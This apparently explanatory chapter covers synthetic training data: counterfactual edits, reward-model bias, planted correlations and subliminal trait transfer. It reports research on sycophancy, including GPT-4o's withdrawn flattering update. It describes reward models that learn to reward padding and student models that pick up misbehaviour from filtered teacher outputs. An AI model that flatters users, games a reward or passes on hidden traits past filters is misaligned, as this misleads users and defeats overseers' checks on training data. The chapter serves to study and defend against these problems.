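| It is negative sentiment | False |
| It is not negative sentiment | True |

When all four appear equally often, "not" gives no information about the answer. The problem arose in the claim slot, which supplied the label, while the opinion slot was balanced from the start.

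### When the user's opinion is evidence

Every user in the template is a professor of linguistics, and the prompt presents every claim as one about linguistics, but the professors are right only half the time. Real experts are right more often than that in their own field, so a model that ignored their opinions would lose useful information.

How much this matters depends on what the model has already learned. Suppose a professor judges such claims correctly 90% of the time. The professor's agreement with a claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

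| Model's own probability that the claim is true | Odds before | Odds after the professor agrees | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 11 | 8% |

A model should defer to the professor if it doesn't know whether the claim is true, but should hardly change its answer if it is sure the claim is false. The filter removes many of the claims on which deferring would be sensible, so the model is mostly trained to judge independently where it has grounds to. But the data contain no examples of when to defer, so the model may also fail to defer on questions it can't answer.

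A designer could add such questions and make the user's reliability depend on who they are. Specialists might be right 90% of the time in their own field, while people who say they are guessing might be right 50% of the time. Someone has to choose these rates, which is the same kind of decision as whether to let a bird classifier use the pond as evidence.

Sycophancy was still a problem two years later. In early tests, Wei and colleagues had found no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT and Bard, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. Templates with one claim and two possible answers leave out much of this behaviour, such as praising a bad business plan in an open conversation.

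### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

A template works if the designer can write the whole prompt. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, 2019) instead asked crowd workers to edit existing film reviews, to keep the variety of real text. The workers had to reverse each review's verdict, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. For example, where a review called a scene in a sports film one of the "worst", a worker might change the word to "wildest" and raise the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

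The method doesn't need a list of nuisance factors, because it balances every word that the workers leave alone across positive and negative reviews. Suppose 100 reviews contain "horror" and 70 of them are negative. The workers reverse all 100 verdicts but leave "horror" in place, because it isn't what makes a review negative. The revised reviews are then 70 positive and 30 negative, so the original and revised sets together have 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "horror".

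The table shows accuracy for two classifiers. The first weighs individual words, and the second is BERT.

| Training reviews | Word-based, original reviews | Word-based, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
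| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The word-based classifier did no better than guessing on revised reviews until it had trained on some. Replacing half of BERT's 3,400 original training reviews with revised ones lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9.0 points on revised ones. Its accuracy also rose by 3.6 to 5.1 points on texts from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, which is better evidence than the gain on revised reviews because no one had edited those texts.

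The balance holds only when the two sets are combined. Of the reviews containing "horror", 70% are still negative in the original set and 70% are positive in the revised set. A model that could tell the sets apart could therefore still use the word to predict the verdict. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could identify revised reviews with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp suggest that this did little harm.

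### How many edits should change the label?

Gardner and colleagues worked out when edited text meets their strict standard, which allows no single word to predict the label. An edit may or may not change the label, and they call the probability that it does the *edit sensitivity*, s.

The calculation is short for a word that the edits leave in place. Let p be the share of positive texts among those that contain the word. After editing, a text is positive if it was positive and the label stayed the same, or if it was negative and the label changed:

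p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

After editing, no bias remains if there was none originally or if half of the edits change the label (s = 0.5). The general result of Gardner and colleagues adds a third case, in which every edit also reverses whether the word is present. They dismiss it as impractical because editors would have to add every missing word to every text.

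For "horror", with 30% positive reviews at the start, the formula gives:

| Edits that change the label | Positive share, edited reviews only | Positive share, original and edited together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Half | 50% | 40% |
| All | 70% | 50% |

A designer who trains only on the edited texts should therefore have half of the edits change the label, while one who also keeps an equal number of originals, as Kaushik and colleagues did, should have every edit change it.

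Gardner and colleagues compared two existing sets of edited texts. One contained yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. For the median word, 43% of the edits changed the answer, and almost none of the words in the edited questions were detectably biased toward either answer. The other contained film reviews. Every edit reversed the review's verdict, and the edited reviews had about as much bias as the originals.

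The proof assumes that an editor's choice of which words to change is independent of whether the label changes. This is unrealistic, because people change particular words in order to change the label. Gardner and colleagues treat their result as a guideline and advise designers to keep measuring the bias as they collect edits.

### What the editors leave alone

Editing can also teach a model to ignore core features, a less obvious problem that Joshi and He analysed in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021). Suppose each reviewer expresses a verdict both through adjectives and in a remark about whether they would watch the film again. If the editors change only the adjectives, the remark will appear equally often with both labels, just as "horror" does, so a model will learn to ignore it.

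Joshi and He's mathematical model represents an edit as a shift in some of an example's features. An ideal edit shifts the core features and leaves the nuisance factors unchanged. An incomplete edit shifts only some of the core features, and a language model trained on such edits fails to learn the others properly. Joshi and He expect incomplete edits to be common when workers rely on a few simple patterns to make minimal changes.

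Data from Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a review's verdict can be reversed in several ways. When two workers edited the same review, only about a quarter of the places that either of them changed were changed by both. Choosing one version, as Kaushik and colleagues did for their dataset, may leave some of the other cues untouched.

The results are also weaker for sentence pairs than for reviews. Huang, Liu and Bowman found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) that adding edited pairs to a small training set improved performance on data from other sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The improvement was associated with a greater variety of word sequences. The edited pairs sometimes made models worse on examples designed to expose shortcuts. Huang, Liu and Bowman see no obvious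 reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, though they still recommend edited pairs for tests.

More varied rewriting may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to reverse the sentiment of reviews without limiting it to minimal changes. Classifiers trained with these rewrites did better than those trained with Kaushik's human edits on most sentiment tests from other sources. The human edits worked better when the test also consisted of human edits, perhaps because the training and test data were similar.

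### Language models that rewrite and judge

Newer language models can make the edits at much lower cost. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) presents an automatic pipeline for editing the sentence pairs in SNLI. A small network given only the second sentence of each pair classified 61.6% of them correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.

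The pipeline starts by scoring every two-word phrase w in the second sentences for each label l:

score = log(number of times w occurs with l) × log(P(l | w) ÷ P(l))

The first factor favours common phrases, and the second favours phrases that point strongly to one label. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, and scores 8.26. "In the" occurs over 33,000 times, but only 42% of those are in contradictions, so it scores about 2.2. Without the first logarithm, "in the" would top the list. The logarithm makes the list easier to read, but the list then misses the slight biases of common words that Gardner's test was designed to catch.

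For examples containing the highest-scoring phrases, the pipeline then does the following:

1. GPT-5 mini rewrites the first sentence so that the label changes, with as few changes as possible. The second sentence stays the same.
2. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge whether the new label is right, the edit is small and the sentence sounds natural.
3. The pipeline discards the pair unless both judges approve it.

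For example, if the second sentence is "The boys are outside", the rewritten first sentence might put the boys' trampoline indoors. Each suspicious phrase then appears once with its old label and once with a new one, so only half the examples containing "nobody is" are labeled as contradictions.

Román Jaimes trained the network further on 14,631 rewritten examples and their originals. In one version, he added an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, drawing a new sample for each pass through the data. *Consistency* in the table is the share of original and rewritten pairs for which the network got both examples right.

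| Further training | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on the new test pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Rewritten pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Rewritten pairs and ordinary examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The ordinary examples prevented most of the loss on SNLI without reducing the gain on the new pairs. They contain the old correlations, but there were apparently too few of these examples to matter.

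The first network could get 61.6% right from the second sentence alone, which is better evidence of a shortcut than the gap between its 81.6% accuracy and 63.5% consistency. Román Jaimes takes that gap as a sign that the network was often right for the wrong reasons, but independent errors on the two halves of a pair would produce most of it, since 81.6% accuracy would then give a consistency of 0.816², or about 67%.

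A bigger problem is that the same pipeline produced the test examples, so some of the improvement may come from learning how GPT-5 mini edits a sentence. The rewriting rules turn entailment into contradiction, contradiction into entailment, and neutral examples into one or the other. Because a rewritten example is never neutral, a network that recognised GPT-5 mini's style could rule out that label. The designer could prevent this by having GPT-5 mini write some neutral examples, and could test for it on pairs that people had edited, such as those of Kaushik and colleagues.

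The judge models may also share the mistakes of the model that wrote the text, since one of them is that same model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that using language models to score or filter data introduces biases specific to those models. Román Jaimes also checked the test pairs by hand.

### Pairs for training a reward model

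The same idea applies to a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between two answers and then scores a language model's answers during training. If people usually choose the longer answer because it contains more information, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model will learn to pad its answers.

Reward models commonly turn two scores into a probability of preference:

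P(A is preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If adding empty phrases to an answer raises its score from a reward model by 1, the model predicts that people would prefer the padded version 73% of the time. A designer can add the two versions to the training data as a counterfactual pair with a target of 50%, which the model can reach only by giving them the same score. The same method works for pairs that differ only in headings, confident tone or agreement with the user.

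Adding comparisons in which the longer answer loses can balance length across the whole set. If the longer answer wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons, adding 400 in which a padded answer loses brings the longer answer's share of wins to 700 of 1,400, or 50%. But this teaches the model that padding is bad, not merely irrelevant, and the model may start to give lower scores to answers that need to be long. The designer should also include pairs in which the longer answer wins because it contains a necessary step, and pairs of equal length in which one answer has an error.

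The edits must not change the content. A language model told to shorten an answer may drop a fact, and the shorter version then deserves a lower score. Training the reward model to score both versions equally would teach it to ignore the missing fact.

### Planting a correlation on purpose

A generator can also add a correlation so that researchers can measure the harm it does. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study *hallucinations*, false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city.

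They linked surnames to some of these attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. A number ρ between 0 and 1 set the strength of the link. With probability ρ, a person received the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise the program drew a value at random. If there are K possible values, then

P(assigned value | surname) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With 100 possible cities, this is 1% for ρ = 0 and about 90% for ρ = 0.9. Everything else about the data stays the same, which would be impossible to arrange with real biographies.

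Wang and colleagues trained language models on texts about 10,000 of the people and then asked the models about people who were not in those texts. They tested several detectors for made-up answers. Some measure how uncertain the model is about its words, and one checks the model's internal activity for signs of falsehood. Some of the detectors worked well without the planted correlation but became much worse as ρ increased, and most had failed at 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters about the invented people.

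The detectors based on uncertainty fail when the surname strongly predicts the city. If the surname carries no information, a model asked about a stranger has to spread its guess over many cities, and the detectors can pick up that uncertainty. When ρ is 0.9, the surname alone supports a confident answer, which looks like a remembered fact. The confidence may be justified on average, if the strangers follow the same rule, but it doesn't show that the model has read anything about the person.

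Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. With a stronger correlation, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they did know. Models with 1 billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

To see whether this happens outside the invented world, they put factual questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models. Nobody knows the value of ρ for real training data, so they used Wikipedia to estimate how closely a question and the model's answer were associated:

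association = articles that mention both ÷ articles that mention either

The models were more confident in strongly associated answers and repeated them more consistently, even when the answers were wrong. In the two open models that allowed the full set of detectors to run, the detectors' performance fell steadily as the association grew stronger, and most did little better than chance on the most strongly associated answers.

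This part of the study is less conclusive than the experiment with invented people. Only ρ changed in that experiment, so the correlation must have caused the failures. Here, two names may appear together because of a real connection, and questions with closely related wrong answers may be harder for other reasons.

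## Traits that pass from a generating model to the model trained on its output

A designer can count how often a surname occurs with a city and adjust the data, because both appear in the text. But text from a language model can also pass on traits of that model that don't appear in the content. In *subliminal learning*, a model with a trait such as a preference for owls generates data on an unrelated subject. A second model trained on that data acquires the trait, even if every mention of owls is filtered out.

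### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. The model that generates the data is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on the data is the *student*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. The teacher receives a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, which tells it that it loves a certain animal. It then continues lists of random numbers.
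2. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The student, a copy of the same model without that system prompt, trains on the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original study, student models whose teacher model favoured owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Computer code and worked solutions to maths problems also transmitted traits. When Cloud and colleagues trained teachers to misbehave in many ways, the students learned to misbehave from lists of numbers, even after a filter had removed numbers with negative associations.

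Cloud and colleagues also looked for the trait in the data. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), language models acting as judges couldn't find it, and neither could models given hundreds or thousands of the examples in their prompt. Shuffling the numbers across all the answers sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, so the effect depended on more than how often each number appeared.

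That isn't true of every model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the answers with a random draw that matched only the teacher's number frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and two of its variants, but only 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models. A designer could detect a signal carried by number frequencies by comparing them with those of an unprompted copy of the teacher, but this check might miss a signal carried in other ways.

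### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. A model with only two weights, u and v, illustrates the idea. Its score for "owl" is 3u + v, and the number it produces is u + 2v.

Training the teacher to raise its owl score changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that score, say by 0.3 for u and 0.1 for v. This raises the owl score by 1.0 and the number by 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

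The student starts with the teacher's original weights and trains only to copy the new number. The weight v has twice as much effect on the number as u, so training raises u by 0.1 and v by 0.2. The number rises by the required 0.5. The owl score also rises by 3 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, half as much as the teacher's did, even though the student had no training on owls.

In general, let g list the effect of each weight on the owl score and h its effect on the number. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives g·h, here 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. For small steps,

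change in the student's owl score = c × (g·h)²

where c is a positive number that depends on the step sizes (0.02 in the example). The square can't be negative. If training the teacher had lowered the number, the student would have lowered it too, and its owl score would still have risen. A student with different starting weights has its own lists, g′ and h′, and the square becomes (g·h) × (g′·h′), which is as likely to be negative as positive if the two models are unrelated.

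The proof covers one training step from the shared starting weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't guarantee the same result over many steps. The proof also doesn't establish how large the effect will be. In many of the experiments, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt.

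### Paraphrases with a fixed meaning

Few designers train models on lists of random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as a description of how microscopes work. GPT-4.1 nano, with a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal, then paraphrased them. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal.

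They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on 10,000 from a teacher without a system prompt. The second student controls for the effects of training on paraphrases in general. The table shows how much more often the first student named the animal as its favourite.

| Animal | Sentences about other subjects | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
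| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

For the last column, the teachers paraphrased sentences such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The dolphin-loving teacher's students still named dolphins more often, by almost as much as before. Softened insults are unlikely to explain this, because a check with another model, followed by manual inspection, found that the teacher had softened or reversed the meaning in only about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases. But no one checked the paraphrases systematically by hand, so subtler differences in meaning remain possible.

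The hostile sentences also did little to counteract the effect, since they didn't make dolphins less popular on their own. Students trained on neutral paraphrases of them named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training. Gisler and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing is too mechanical a task to turn a student against dolphins. Text that did so might still cancel the effect.

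### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on a particular training method, *LoRA*, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, LoRA trains two thin grids, one 1,000 by r and the other r by 1,000, and adds a scaled version of their product to the original. The number r is the *rank*. At rank 8, LoRA trains 16,000 weights, while *full fine-tuning* trains all 1,000,000 original weights.

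They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 lists of numbers for each animal. The table shows how often the model then named that animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
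| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

The effect generally rose and then fell as the rank increased, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues also found it in Gemma 3 4B but saw almost none in Llama 3.1 8B.

Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with that prompt but 0.9% of the time with Qwen's usual prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact. The result also means that testing a student with a single system prompt could miss a very strong trait.

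Nief and colleagues' case against full fine-tuning is weaker than their title suggests, because they used the same learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, for every rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the best learning rate depends on the rank when LoRA is scaled the way Nief and colleagues scaled it. Some of the rise and fall in the table may therefore come from a rate that suited some ranks better than others.

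LoRA may make the effect easier to produce, but later experiments also found it without LoRA. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned students of a teacher with a preference for cats generated pictures of cats more often than the original model, Qwen3-VL, did. The same study also trained LoRA students on 100,000 lists, ten times as many as Nief and colleagues used. The log-probability of the trait answer rose by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 48 and 31. Even an effect limited to LoRA would matter, because many people fine-tune models with it.

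### Meaning or noise?

Hadley and Gultepe asked what links the animal to the numbers. The link could be meaningful; for example, a teacher model that favors cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Or it could come from accidental connections in the weights, which the student shares because it is a copy of the same model.

Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should drown out meaningful connections but add accidental ones. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which supports the explanation based on accidental connections. But the noise might also have made the students easier to influence in general. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they tried only one version of the experiment.

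This is consistent with the LoRA paper's main claim. Hadley and Gultepe trained all their students with LoRA at rank 8, so they didn't test whether the effect also occurs with full fine-tuning. Accidental connections could carry the trait whether or not the student needs LoRA to pick it up.

The two papers report different results for Llama 3.1 8B. Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect, while Hadley and Gultepe's students of prompted teachers named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 lists with about 5,000 weight updates and searched for settings that worked, while Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists and about 450 updates. Failing to find the effect in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model is immune.

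### Looking for the trait inside a model

If people and language models can't find the trait in the data, a designer could examine how the data affect the student's computations. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while it processes text. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to make a certain behaviour more likely, such as talking about cats.

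Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that a system prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns to imitate it. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the effect almost disappeared. They also tested preferences for 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B. For four of them, adding the vector never made the untrained model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. A designer could use this to test, before training a student, whether a known trait is likely to pass.

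Unlike Blank and colleagues, Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a steering vector only when the teacher had been given one directly, not when it had a system prompt. The two studies used mostly different models and built their vectors differently. Blank and colleagues compared activations with and without the system prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests such as "Tell me about cats". But Hadley and Gultepe also trained vectors directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, and these didn't reliably produce the preference either, so the disagreement remains.

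Hadley and Gultepe propose auditing the data with *gradients*, which measure how a small change in each activation would alter the training error. Without training the model, the designer runs it on the data, averages the gradients and checks whether the average aligns with the steering vector for a suspected trait.

| Source of the numbers | What the gradients revealed |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2B with a steering vector | A clear match with the right animal |
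| Llama 3.1 8B with a steering vector | A weaker match |
| Either model with a system prompt | Nothing useful |

The method therefore failed for prompted teachers, which are much more common in practice. It also needed a list of candidate animals, and Hadley and Gultepe doubt they would have identified the right one without it. Examining the activations themselves revealed nothing, even for steered teachers.

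### What changing the base model prevents

Generating data with one language model and training an unrelated one on it avoids the strongest form of the effect. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect doesn't occur between unrelated models, but Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer in every combination they tested. They trained many students on lists of numbers and counted those that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

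| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls, so the typical rise across all students is smaller. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

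Two models with different names may still share starting weights, for example if two companies fine-tuned the same open model. The designer should therefore check where each model came from.

Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's offers less protection if the student trains on the teacher's next-word probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher with the same base model.

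Changing the model does not remove visible hints from the training text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes normal-looking text that transferred positive sentiment about New York City or Ronald Reagan between model families. Gisler and colleagues note that associations with the subject remained in that text after filtering, so part of the transfer may be ordinary learning from content.

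### Which generators are exposed

Programs, grammars and rendering engines have no learned preferences to pass on. They can create accidental correlations, such as one between the number of rules in a logic problem and its answer, but a designer can look for those in the examples. A text template is equally safe if people wrote the text that fills its slots. If a language model wrote that text, or paraphrased it to add variety, the data may pass on the model's traits.

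A language model may also pass on traits when it only selects data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing examples by how well they agree with a prompted teacher and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Training on these examples can transmit the teacher's trait even though the teacher wrote none of the text. The method selects for the trait on purpose, so an ordinary quality filter may not have the same effect.

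A designer who needs a language model to generate data can test it for unwanted traits first, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. This won't catch everything, because the teacher's traits don't fully determine the student's. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, moving the statements of preference from the end to the start of the teacher's training documents substantially reduced how much of the preference the student acquired, though the teacher's own preference stayed about as strong. The student therefore needs testing too, ideally with the system prompts it will have in use and against a control student trained on another generator's data. These tests cover only traits that someone thought to check, and *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that no method yet reliably predicts which traits will pass to the student.

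## Combining synthetic and real data

Generated pictures also contain traces of the model that made them, such as slightly unnatural textures. If one generator made the whole training set, every picture has the same kind of traces, so they don't help predict the label. But a designer with 2,000 photographs of birds will usually want to keep them and generate only what is missing. A network trained on the mixture can learn to treat generated pictures differently from photographs.

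### Filling the rare groups

Suppose the designer generates 900 pictures for each of the two small groups.

| Group | Photographs | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Landbird on land | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 900 | 950 |

The groups are now equal, so P(landbird | water) = 950/1,900 = 50%, and the background alone gives no information about the bird. But among pictures with water backgrounds, landbirds still make up 50/1,000 = 5% of the photographs and 900/900 = 100% of the generated pictures.

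A *source marker*, written G, is whatever lets a model tell synthetic examples from real ones. It doesn't predict the label by itself either, since half the generated pictures show waterbirds. Together, the background and the source marker almost determine the label:

| | Water in the background | Land in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Answer "waterbird" | Answer "landbird" |
| Generated picture | Answer "landbird" | Answer "waterbird" |

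This rule classifies 3,700 of the 3,800 pictures correctly (97.4%) without using the bird. When people use the model, every picture is a photograph, so only the first row applies. That row is the original background rule, which has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

### Why adding more pictures can't fix it

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that this problem doesn't depend on the number of pictures added. If the nuisance factor predicts the label in the real data, then however much synthetic data the designer adds,

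P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

for at least one combination of background and source. For the two sides to be equal everywhere, landbirds would have to make up the same share of the photographs with water as of the photographs with land. Those shares are 5% and 95%, and generating more pictures changes neither.

The theorem assumes that the designer keeps all the real examples. If the designer instead discarded 900 photographs from each large group, every group would have 50, and adding any balanced synthetic set would not create the link. However, this would waste 90% of the photographs. The designer could also replace the background in every photograph, including those in the common groups, and train only on the edited pictures. G would then be the same for every training example.

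The theorem also doesn't apply to reweighting, which changes how much each photograph counts. Group DRO, for example, can treat every combination of label, background and source as a separate group. But including source doubles the number of groups, which Qraitem and colleagues say makes training harder, especially when the rare groups have few real examples.

The theorem concerns the labels in a dataset, but a model is harmed only if it can tell the sources apart and uses the difference. Networks can easily do the first. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) reports over 98% accuracy at separating real from generated images on CIFAR-10, even though the generator was trained on the same photographs.

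Newer generators still leave these traces. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) captioned photographs of big cats and bears and had four recent image models recreate them from the captions. A network separated the copies from the photographs almost perfectly. They then trained a classifier on generated pictures with correct labels and photographs with swapped labels. It was wrong on at most 0.5% of the generated pictures and on 99.25% of the photographs. A network can therefore learn to give opposite answers depending on the source, as the table of answers requires.

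Ordinary training may not teach a model to rely on the source marker. The CIFAR-10 study also found that a classifier trained to recognise objects in photographs represented real and generated pictures in much the same way. A designer can check for this reliance by testing the model on new generated pictures of the common groups, which the generated training data left out. A model that relies on the source marker would label a generated landbird on land as a waterbird.

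### From Fake to Real

Qraitem and colleagues' remedy is to train on the two sources one after the other:

1. Train the network on a synthetic set with the same number of pictures in every group.
2. Continue training on the real data, either in the ordinary way or with a method such as Group DRO.

G is constant within each stage, so the network can't use it to predict the label. In the first stage the background doesn't help predict the label either, so the network has to learn to recognise the bird.

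They compared this with two ways of mixing the sources. *Uniform synthetic balancing* adds synthetic images to the rare groups until all groups are the same size, as in the bird example. *Additive synthetic balancing* adds a synthetic set that is already balanced. With 1,800 generated birds, 450 in each group, the share of landbirds among all pictures with water rises from 5% to 500/1,900, or 26%. This weakens the original correlation but doesn't remove it.

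The experiments used three datasets. In CelebA-HQ, the task is to recognise smiles, with gender as the nuisance factor. In UTK-Face, it is to recognise gender, with age as the nuisance factor. SpuCo Animals has four classes, small dogs, big dogs, landbirds and waterbirds, each with a usual background. The researchers removed examples from the rare groups to set the *bias ratio*, the share of each class that fits the correlation, to 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9%. SpuCo Animals started at 95%. Every scheme used the same number of synthetic images, made with Stable Diffusion v1.4.

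The table shows accuracy on real pictures from SpuCo Animals, averaged over the bias ratios. The second column gives every group equal weight.

| Training | Worst group | Average of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Balanced synthetic only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Mixed, rare groups filled | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Mixed, balanced set added | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Real first, then balanced synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
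| Balanced synthetic first, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

The last three rows use the same kinds of data in different ways. Separating the sources raised worst-group accuracy from 48.9% to 59.6%, and putting the real pictures last raised it to 72.6%. The first gain is uncertain because both results have margins of more than 5 points. Avoiding the source marker explains only part of the advantage, and training last on the kind of picture used in the test seems to matter at least as much.

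Qraitem and colleagues report improvements in worst-group accuracy of up to 20% over earlier methods. On UTK-Face, averaged over the bias ratios, their method reached 56.2%, compared with 36.5% for filling the rare groups and 40.2% for adding a balanced set. The gain is large, but guessing would give 50%. In other cases the method only matched the other methods. It improved Group DRO by 13 points on average, but last-layer retraining by only 4.

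Balancing the synthetic data accounts for about half of the gain on CelebA-HQ. Worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic pictures and 82.3% with the two-stage method. When the synthetic set had the same correlation as the real one, accuracy still rose to 69.6%, perhaps because the network benefited from more pictures of faces. When the prompts left out gender, accuracy reached only 77.6%, since Stable Diffusion has gender imbalances of its own.

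### How the second stage can bring the bias back

The real data are as biased in the second stage as they were at the start. Suppose the first stage produces a network that recognises birds well in generated pictures but is right on only 85% of the photographs, because real plumage looks different. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the photographs. Further training on the photographs can therefore lower the error by teaching the network to use the background.

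Group DRO or balanced sampling in the second stage counteracts this, and each added about 3 points to worst-group accuracy across the three datasets. But these methods need real examples from the rare groups. At a bias ratio of 99.9%, the 2,000 bird photographs would include only one waterbird on land and one landbird on water.

*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on balanced synthetic images, then retrains only the last layer on all the real data. This limits how much the network can relearn spurious correlations. The last layer could still learn to use the background if the rest of the network detects it, so the method depends on the first stage teaching the network little about backgrounds.

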